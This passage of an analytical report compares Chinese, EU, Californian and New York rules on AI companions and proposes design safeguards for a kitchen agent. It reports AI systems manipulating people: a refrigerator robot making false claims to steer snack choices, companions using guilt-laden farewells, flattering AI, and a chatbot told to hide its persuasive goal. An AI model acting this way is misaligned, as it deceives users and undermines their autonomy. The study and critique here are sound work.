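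It is harder to say how the rules apply to the proactive engine. The robot must stop talking when its owner tells it to, but Article 19 does not specify when it may start again. A robot that asked fifteen minutes later whether its owner was lonely would comply with the wording but defeat much of the rule's purpose. The reminder after two hours of "continuous use" is also hard to apply. Continuous use is easy to time in an app, but a robot in the living room may speak for half a minute, wait twenty minutes and speak again. ElliQ's users in New York also talked to it in short exchanges, so they might never receive a reminder. The U1's battery lasts two to four hours, which leaves time for one reminder on most charges and two at most.

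The clearest conflict with the rules concerns a charitable plan by UBTech, which announced that in 2026 it would donate 100 customised robots that reproduce the face and voice of "designated individuals". The company wants its donations to help groups including children growing up apart from their parents and older people living alone. It did not specify whom the robots would imitate, or for which recipients. A robot that reproduced an absent mother for her eight-year-old would almost certainly break the ban on virtual relatives for minors, even if the child's guardian approved. The draft would also have banned a robot that reproduced a dead husband for his 80-year-old widow. The final text allows it, subject to the general rules on dependence and the duty to give older users guidance. The regulators' reasons for this large change are not obvious from the text. An adult can reasonably choose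 to have such a robot, though she may not be able to predict how it will affect her grief.

UBTech told China Daily that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". This description helps the company answer critics, but a court or regulator would presumably also consider how the robots talk. According to a headline on 每经网, a Chinese business news site, the U1 is for sale only to adults, though children could still live in a home with one.

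On 4 July, four days after the launch, two industry bodies, the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation, issued an initiative on emotional companion humanoids. They urged companies to practise "technology for good", and China Daily reported that UBTech had already moved to put the principles into practice. Such an initiative can encourage companies that want to behave well, but it carries no fine, and representatives of the industry it addresses helped write it.

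### Few robots at home, and no known penalties

UBTech reported 13,361 orders by the day of the launch. *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (王, 2026) reports that the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in all of 2025. The new orders had yet to be delivered, with the first deliveries due in September.

On 28 September, customer service at UBTech's shop on the retail site JD.com told a reporter that the robot was still on pre-sale and had not shipped. The same morning, the company told the newspaper that deliveries had begun, in batches and in order of booking (杨, 2026, *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*). Both statements could be true if only a few robots had shipped.

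In November the car dealer Yongda agreed to buy 400 U1 Pros for delivery by the end of the year. 东方财富网's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026) calls this the first public bulk order for the model. But 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026) reports that Yongda will use the robots for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, so they will not be in homes. A UBTech vice-president has estimated that humanoids need at least another eight to ten years to enter homes. So although the U1 is a good test of what the rules mean, it is so far a poor source of evidence about how such robots affect people.

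No penalty under the Measures against UBTech or any other companion provider seems to have become public by early December 2026. The rules had been in force for less than five months, and Chinese regulators can also summon a company's managers for a private talk, which might leave no public record.

The fines are small. The maximum of 200,000 yuan applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results, and it is little more than the price of one U1 Pro. The customer orders reported in June would be worth at least 1.6 billion yuan if every customer paid. A company has more reason to fear being ordered to stop registering users or to close the service.

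### Europe: manipulation that causes significant harm

The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for AI companions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to distort people's decisions.

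A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. A robot that persuaded a confused 85-year-old to hand over her savings would be an obvious case. The ban does not list loneliness, and the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of a minority as examples of a vulnerable situation, so a lawyer would have to argue that a 40-year-old man's isolation also counts.

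Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This requirement matters for an app that imitates a human friend, but adds little for a robot cat or a talking refrigerator. It also does not address the emotional deception of a user who knows that a robot is a machine but still half believes that it misses her.

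The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools but leaves it legal at home. China's Measures don't ban it anywhere.

### California and New York: disclosure and suicide prevention

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines much as the state's toy ban does. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. Singer and Sheehan compare California's reminder after three hours with China's after two. As enacted, California's reminder is for users the operator knows are minors, while China's is for all ages.

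New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires a similar procedure for handling suicide risk. Operators must also notify users, adults as well as children, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

| | China | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder during long use | Every 2 hours | None | Every 3 hours, known minors | Every 3 hours |
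| Specific ban on obstructing exit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on manipulation | If it harms lawful rights and interests | If significant harm is likely | None in this law | None in this law |
| Who acts on a violation | Regulators | Regulators | Injured users, through the courts | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure of the service | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $15,000 a day |

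The basic difference in method, according to Singer and Sheehan, is that China prescribes what companies must build and supervises them centrally, while California leaves companies more freedom and lets people sue if something goes wrong. Lawsuits work much better for a family that has lost a child and can point to a transcript than for a person who has slowly stopped calling her friends, because she would find it harder to prove an injury and show that the chatbot caused it.

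### A refrigerator under these laws

NOM, the refrigerator robot, used a script that included false claims to influence which snacks people chose. Each choice did almost no harm, so NOM is a hard case for laws written to address suicide and addiction.

In China, a refrigerator that only recommended food would probably fall outside the Measures. But NOM also chatted with people, and a commercial version that remembered its owner's troubles might be covered. Even then, the ban on manipulation requires both an unreasonable decision and harm to the user's lawful rights or interests, and taking the oats instead of an apple is neither. A manufacturer could probably avoid the Measures by removing the small talk, even if it kept the invented title "certified nutrition robot".

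Under the EU Act, that phrase could well count as a deceptive technique, and the experiment suggests that the script changed decisions. But the claim would fail because the harm was not significant. The preamble covers harms that build up over time, so there might be a slim chance of success if a person with diabetes had bought pudding at their refrigerator's suggestion every evening for three years. Someone would still have to show that the refrigerator was responsible, rather than the supermarket or the person's own taste. Under the preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are also not manipulative in themselves.

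The duty to disclose that the speaker is an AI would not help either. Anyone can see that a face projected inside a fridge is not a person, and they would not learn from the disclosure that the water was chilled for everybody.

The California and New York laws would cover the refrigerator only if it counted as a companion. NOM with a long memory might meet California's definition. New York's definition, which the toy law borrows, is harder to meet because the system must also ask unprompted emotional questions. If either law applied, it would require a notice to the owner and a procedure for responding to suicide risk, but the recommendations could continue as before.

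Ordinary consumer law seems a better fit. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid false claims that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they otherwise wouldn't, and they don't require significant harm. They could apply to a refrigerator that falsely announced a yoghurt shortage to sell more. They fit less well if the claim only leads someone to take a pot already on the shelf, because nobody is buying anything. These laws mostly don't cover a robot that nags, flatters or fibs about food its owner has already paid for. That gap may be tolerable if the flattery is rare, but less so if a household hears it ten times a day.

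### Detecting dependence without monitoring emotions

Of the three sets of rules, only China's require companies to act on dependence itself. The main objection is that nobody has defined dependence, and the Measures give no threshold for when it becomes "excessive". Time spent talking to a robot is an unreliable measure, because a man who does so for three hours every Sunday may be enjoying a hobby, while a woman who does so for ten minutes may be unable to sleep without it.

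Defenders can answer that Chinese regulators often write the principle first and the details later. Singer and Sheehan describe how China's rules on generative AI began with broad demands, followed some months later by a technical document with testing procedures. The standards committee had called for submissions on a standard for human-like AI before the Measures were final. In July 2026, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still listed supporting standards as work to be done, according to Economic Information Daily. Until those standards exist, two companies can treat the same user differently and both believe they comply.

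Better standards would not remove the conflict with privacy. To warn people who are becoming dependent, a company has to find them, and the obvious way is to analyse what they confide, how they sound and when they return. The draft explicitly required this. The final text drops the duty to assess everyone's emotions, but still expects providers to be able to warn of dependence and to act when they "discover" it. The change spares users some monitoring, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for dependence, since they are expected to act only on what they discover. The safety assessment limits this incentive by requiring companies to report on hours of use and on how they recognise people in extreme distress.

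Detecting dependence would also produce many mistakes. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users are dependent, and that a detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would find 45 of the dependent users but wrongly flag 95 of the others, so about two-thirds of its warnings would go to people who don't need them. UBTech's 90% figure is for recognising emotions, which is probably an easier task. It is also a different one, because a dependent user may be cheerful and a sad user may be in mourning.

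That error rate is a nuisance when the result is a pop-up, but it matters more when the provider contacts a relative. The Measures allow this only for serious financial loss or a clear danger to life, where speed may justify a mistake, but the emergency contact is not always safe to tell. For example, a woman who confides that she can't go on living with her husband may have given his phone number when she registered.

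The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, objected on similar grounds to the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation in a crisis. He argued that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final text no longer requires a takeover, although a provider may still choose to intervene this way.

Part of the conflict is avoidable. A timer inside the robot can count hours of use without recording conversations, and the robot can follow a rule to stop when told without building a profile of its owner. It could also show its owner a private chart of their use and let them judge it for themselves. These measures would miss some people whom a more intrusive system might identify. I still think they are the better starting point for a home, because the intrusive system would monitor everyone to find a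 minority, using a concept that its own regulators have not yet defined.

董 and 汪 object that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. This would cover a severely depressed man of 35, who currently gets no more protection than a healthy man of the same age, but it would also give companies a reason to work out who is depressed.

### Whether restrictions would hurt lonely people

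A therapist might worry about a different group, clients who are housebound, bereaved or frightened of other people, and for whom the alternative to a companion robot may be no company at all. On a bad night, a notice that "this is an AI" could feel like a rebuke. If rules on dependence make companies nervous, the companies may also make their products colder or turn difficult users away, which would most hurt the people with the fewest other comforts.

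The draft gave grounds for this fear because it told providers to restrict or end the service for a user who presented a major safety risk, which could have cut someone off at the worst moment. The final text instead applies this to major risks in the service itself. The Measures also encourage companionship for older people, don't limit how many hours adults can use the service, and leave adults free to have a virtual partner. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement, which they could do without making companions less kind.

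The objection is stronger for minors. Because the ban has no exception for treatment, a grieving 16-year-old is not allowed to talk to an imitation of her late father, even if her mother and her therapist both think it would help. Defenders of the ban can reply that she can still use a companion that doesn't pretend to be family, and that a company can't reliably tell her apart from a girl who would withdraw into the imitation for a year.

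Neither side has much evidence yet. The chatbot trials by MIT and OpenAI and by Guingrich and Graziano lasted four weeks at most, and neither tested what happens when a company restricts a companion. China's assessment reports will contain hours of use, ages and complaints for every large companion service in the country. If regulators let independent researchers study those figures with names removed, the researchers could compare how heavy users fared before and after a company changed its companion's reminders or goodbyes.

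## Design safeguards and how well they would work

Laws on human-like AI mostly address severe harm. They leave the makers of talking appliances to decide whose goals an agent serves, what it records and how it reacts to a refusal. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed rules for these decisions since the 1990s but have tested few of them.

### From ethical principles to technical standards

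Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published an early set of principles for persuasive technology in 1999. They asked whether the motives, methods and outcome would be acceptable if a person did the persuading. Someone who used exaggerated fears to make a stranger eat fruit would be acting badly, so a machine shouldn't do it either. They held a machine's creators responsible for every outcome the creators could reasonably have predicted. Their "golden" principle is that designers shouldn't use persuasion they wouldn't accept themselves. This protects people less than it seems to, because an engineer who has never worried about food might welcome ten reminders a day about sugar, while someone recovering from an eating disorder could find them unbearable.

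In 2016 the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots should nudge their owners to behave more ethically. A robot that encouraged generosity might satisfy the 1999 principles, since friends do the same, but its owner may have wanted the robot only for company.

Google DeepMind's 2024 report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, recommends that relationships with assistants benefit users, preserve their autonomy and avoid "unwarranted emotional entanglement". It also says assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, but leaves open whose claims should prevail when, for example, a developer wants to sell users a product. Seymour's *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home* (2020) gives a clearer answer, describing a "respectful Alexa" that is loyal to its users and puts their needs before the manufacturer's.

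Standards bodies have turned some of these ideas into guidance for companies. The British Standards Institution's *Robots and robotic devices* (BS 8611; BSI, 2023), a guide to the ethical design of robots, covers psychological and social hazards but warns that its measures may not be enough in every situation. The *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), from the international engineering association IEEE, covers machines that imitate empathy. In June 2026, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) extended that standard to general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or partner.

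The standards most relevant to a refrigerator that recommends snacks are unfinished. IEEE has been preparing its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (P7008) since 2017. It would require companies to produce evidence that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. IEEE defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations", so the term covers open recommendations as well as tricks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an international standard on nudging with AI, is also a draft.

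Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethics studies, only six of which were empirical. They found many calls for oversight but no tested techniques for making agents less human-like.

### Autonomy: goals, honest appeals and refusals

An agent respects its user's goals if it recommends only what serves a goal the user has chosen and can change. This is easier to check when the goal is narrow. If the goal is "less sugar", anyone can compare the sugar content on the recommended yoghurt's label with that of other yoghurts. A goal like "eat better" is vague enough to justify almost any sponsor's product. Neither the washing-machine experiments nor the refrigerator study compared goals that people set themselves with goals set by the maker, so it is unknown whether people follow their own goals more readily.

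Users also need to know when an agent serves somebody else's goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two ways of telling them. They had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive goal.

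| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because 98 to 99% of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI. Revealing the instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. It also made people rate the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale, but did not make them significantly angrier.

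A kitchen agent might lose less influence by disclosing its goal than the chatbot in the experiment did. That chatbot was promoting a campaign's policy to people who had not asked for its views, and it had been instructed to conceal its goal, which is more damning than anything an honestly designed appliance would have to disclose. Someone who asked for help eating less sugar already knows why the agent recommends plain yoghurt. If a dairy company pays for the recommendation, disclosing this may well reduce its effect, which is a good reason to require disclosure. But people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day, and its accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

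Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also asked designers to disclose their motives and methods, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. If disclosure can halve an agent's influence, as the experiment suggests, almost any designer with a worthy goal could claim this exception.

Their rule against misinformation has no exception. They imagine a scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. If another scale contradicts it, she may stop trusting all persuasive devices. The false appeals made by NOM, the refrigerator robot, would have broken this rule. If a device uses a fixed script, its maker can write down the fact that supports each line and delete any line without one. A language model composes new sentences, so the maker would have to restrict it, for example to approved phrases with figures taken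 from food labels. Such limits would make the conversation duller, and honest lines may also persuade fewer people.

An agent that accepts a refusal and doesn't ask again also protects autonomy, because people don't have to defend their choices to a machine. It should provoke less resistance than one that pressures people. However, it is less useful to someone who refuses in haste and later regrets it.

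### Privacy: where the data goes and who agreed

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander distinguished "little sister" technologies, which use information only to influence the person it concerns, from "big brother" technologies, which pass it to others. A sink that scolds a child for leaving the tap running is a little sister technology, but it becomes a big brother technology once it also reports the child to a parent, even if no data leaves the house.

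Processing speech inside the device keeps recordings away from the company. Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, examined how this affects people's concerns. Each of 1,290 British owners of voice assistants read one of 24 descriptions of a fictional assistant that either worked offline, used its maker's online services, or also used other companies' services. On a seven-point scale, people rated a privacy breach about half a point more likely for the online assistants than for the offline one. Their worry about burglary or fraud was highest when the assistant also used other companies' services.

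These answers concern imaginary products. Local processing also requires better hardware in the appliance and may limit what the agent can understand. When the agent must use the internet, Seymour suggests mixing real requests with false ones, for example by asking for the weather in five extra cities. This could hide where a user lives, but a company that receives the user's voice would still have the recording.

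A light, a shutter or a display can show people when a device is sensing. Seymour tested a privacy assistant called Aretha in three homes for six weeks. It showed which companies each device contacted, taught the residents about privacy and eventually let them block connections. The residents first asked where their data went, and later why those companies needed it. The blocking tool did not meet their needs, but it prompted them to look for other controls. Three households are too few to show how common such reactions would be.

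Explanations can have unexpected effects. All the descriptions that Seymour and Such used explained how the assistant worked, and some added facts about privacy, security or reliability. When facts about reliability accompanied those about privacy, people worried more that the assistant would fail, by 0.84 points. For privacy concerns, Seymour and Such report significant differences between privacy explanations and those about reliability or security, but none between privacy explanations and the description without added facts. They conclude that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns, but the other explanations may have alarmed people while the privacy facts did little.

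Even if privacy explanations reassure people, that may not be a good thing. One description included the fact that a mistake could send the user's address and card details to the wrong company, and someone who feels calmer after reading this is no safer. A privacy display should therefore come with a control, such as a switch that disconnects the microphone.

Keeping data only briefly limits what a thief, an employee or a suspicious partner can find. Brief storage may matter even for agents without much personality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship and found that people felt comfortable sharing personal information with every version. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that confiding in an AI companion can also heighten dependence and attachment. An agent that doesn't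 invite confidences might therefore protect both privacy and emotional life.

Separate consent would let each resident decide whether the agent may keep a profile of them. This is hard to build, because an agent that identifies people by voice may need a sample of someone's voice to ignore them. It could instead recognise a phone or key tag that the consenting resident carries, though it would make mistakes whenever the resident and the device were apart.

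### Emotional life: restraint, use and endings

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) advises designers to avoid unnecessary language that implies a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions. It does not object to every use of "I", since "I can't find the yoghurt" implies much less than "I missed you". The paper cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which emotionally empathetic language made an agent seem more human when it identified itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. So makers can't assume that telling users the agent is a chatbot cancels the effect of its emotional language.

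Reducing emotional language a little may not be enough either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* found that relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, and that attachment was highest when the relationship-seeking was moderate. A maker who tones down an extremely affectionate agent could therefore make people more attached to it. Plain, practical language seems safer for a kitchen appliance, though some people will enjoy it less.

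A ban on designing for longer use would change what companies measure. Ferrario and colleagues summarise proposals for AI companions by Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who want companies to replace engagement targets with measures of well-being. They also propose session limits suited to the user's age and encouraging users to spend time with real people. Session limits are easy to program, but they may target the wrong habit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use chatbots and how their use changes over time indicate dependence better than session length does.

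Measuring well-being requires the company to ask personal questions or infer the answers, and the company could choose a measure that suits it. Some rules need no measurement, such as a ban on lines like "Please don't leave, I need you!", which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested in one of its experiments on farewells.

Makers should also plan for the end of the service. The closure of Moxie's maker showed how suddenly a child can lose a robot, and adults can form strong bonds too. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), active users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology tested. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet.

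When a company discontinues an agent, it can give notice, keep basic functions working and let people save conversations they value. Setting money aside for these measures raises the price and is hardest for small companies, which may be the most likely to fail. An update that changes an agent's personality can also feel like a loss, so users should be able to keep the old version for a while, although it may contain the faults that the update fixes.

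### Reminders that the agent is a machine

Some laws require reminders that a chatbot isn't human, partly in the hope that people will become less attached to it. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the evidence does not support this hope (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). People who have relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to. They may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen their attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone.

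Their paper is an opinion piece, so it shows that reminders might backfire but not how often they do. Some other evidence fits their argument. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness" in which users feel connected to a chatbot while knowing that it can't truly care for them. It also cites a three-week study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot and felt closer to it when it disclosed things about itself. Changing what the agent says may limit attachment more than repeatedly reminding users that it is software.

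The claim about confiding is less secure. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people shared more personal information when they believed the chatbot was a person. But that experiment changed what people believed they were talking to, while a reminder usually tells regular users something they already know. The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was closer to a reminder, and it had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt about the chatbot. However, participants' conversations with the chatbot lasted only a few turns, too short for much attachment to form.

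Researchers also disagree about when reminders should appear. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests giving them during emotionally charged exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they could do the most harm. A trial could randomly assign regular users to reminders at the start of a conversation, during emotional exchanges or not at all, and track their attachment and distress for several months. Until there are results, it seems sensible for the agent to identify itself clearly at the start and answer honestly whenever someone asks what it is, but not to interrupt a person in distress with a reminder.

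### A specification for a kitchen agent

Suppose Marta and Tom share a refrigerator. Marta wants to eat less sugar, especially in the evening. Tom likes chocolate pudding and doesn't want advice.

Marta enters her goal and chooses the hours between eight and ten, when the agent may speak if the door opens while her phone is nearby. It has no face, and it can't recognise anyone's face or voice. It first asks whether she would like a suggestion, without mentioning sugar, because Tom may have opened the door while her phone lay on the counter. A light comes on, and the microphone listens for ten seconds. If she says yes, a camera checks the shelf, and the agent compares two snacks using figures from their labels.

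| Situation | The agent may say | It may not say |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens at nine | "Would you like a suggestion?" | "Back for more sugar?" |
| Marta says yes | "The plain yoghurt has 6 grams of sugar. The pudding has 19." | "I saved this yoghurt just for you." |
| Marta says no | "Okay." | "But you promised me." |
| She asks whether it minds | "No. I'm software, and it's your choice." | "It does make me a little sad." |
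| She asks what Tom has eaten | "I don't keep track of that." | "He's had three puddings." |
| She says good night | "Good night." | "Stay a minute. It's lonely in here." |

The agent treats a spoken no or ten seconds of silence as a refusal and drops the suggestion for that visit. After two refusals in one evening, it makes no more suggestions until the next evening, though Marta can still ask it questions. It doesn't mention the refusals the next evening. If she refuses twice on five evenings within a month, it sends one message to her phone asking whether she wants the suggestions to continue. If she doesn't answer, it turns them off.

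This rule is also safer for anyone whose needs the agent can't detect. Someone who takes insulin and has low blood sugar may need the pudding quickly, and an argument about yoghurt would delay them.

The agent stores Marta's goal, her chosen hours and any foods she doesn't want it to suggest. It also keeps a count of each evening's refusals, which it deletes at midnight, and a monthly count of evenings with two refusals. This data never leaves the refrigerator. The agent deletes sound and pictures within seconds and never records what anyone ate.

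The agent also doesn't keep a running count of the food, because Marta could subtract what she ate and work out how many puddings Tom had. She can count them herself, but the agent shouldn't do it for her.

Tom has to agree to the microphone and camera even though the agent doesn't advise him. Either resident can switch them off at any time, but both must agree to switch them back on. This gives Tom a veto over help that Marta wants, so a version on her phone should work without sensors in the kitchen. It could suggest snacks from a list she has written, but it couldn't detect whether the yoghurt had run out.

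The maker is not allowed to accept payment for recommendations. If the company closes, the agent will keep working because it doesn't need a server, though its product figures will become less complete as new products appear. The agent would probably influence fewer choices than NOM, which recommended something on every visit. A fair trial would compare it with a printed list of low-sugar snacks on the refrigerator door, which costs almost nothing and records no data.

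### Where the safeguards conflict

Marta might later want more personal advice, such as a warning about the times she is most likely to want something sweet. The agent could learn these times only by recording her choices for several weeks. She could allow this for a fixed period, approve a rule such as "suggest fruit at four on workdays", and then have the agent delete the records. That keeps most of the benefit, but the rule won't update if she changes jobs and it no longer suits her.

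Detecting dependence conflicts with privacy even more sharply, as China's rules show. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked for signs of emotional overreliance in users' conversations with AI companions. One participant had told a companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". A kitchen agent has little reason to keep such conversations. Users of a companion robot could choose to have software on the device look for warning signs and show the result only to them. This would help some people, though those in the most trouble might ignore it.

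How warm an agent should be is also hard to decide. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people on AI that frequently affirms its users' views. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred this kind of AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, its users became less satisfied with their real social interactions and almost as likely to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

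Removing the flattery could therefore take away something people value while protecting something they value more, though the loss may be smaller than it feels. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. A supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting with another student did reduce it. But first-year students have many potential friends nearby, so the result may not apply to a widow who can't leave her flat. For her, a warm chatbot that doesn't use flattery or guilt seems a better compromise than a cold one.

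Some people want an agent that doesn't accept their first refusal. A user may know on Sunday that she will refuse advice on Friday and regret it on Saturday. If she sets the goal, she should be able to ask the agent to be more persistent, but a rule that every refusal is final would prevent this. The agent could let her schedule one extra reminder for Friday evening, written in her own words. If she refuses that too, it should stop, because she may know something on Friday that she didn't know on Sunday.
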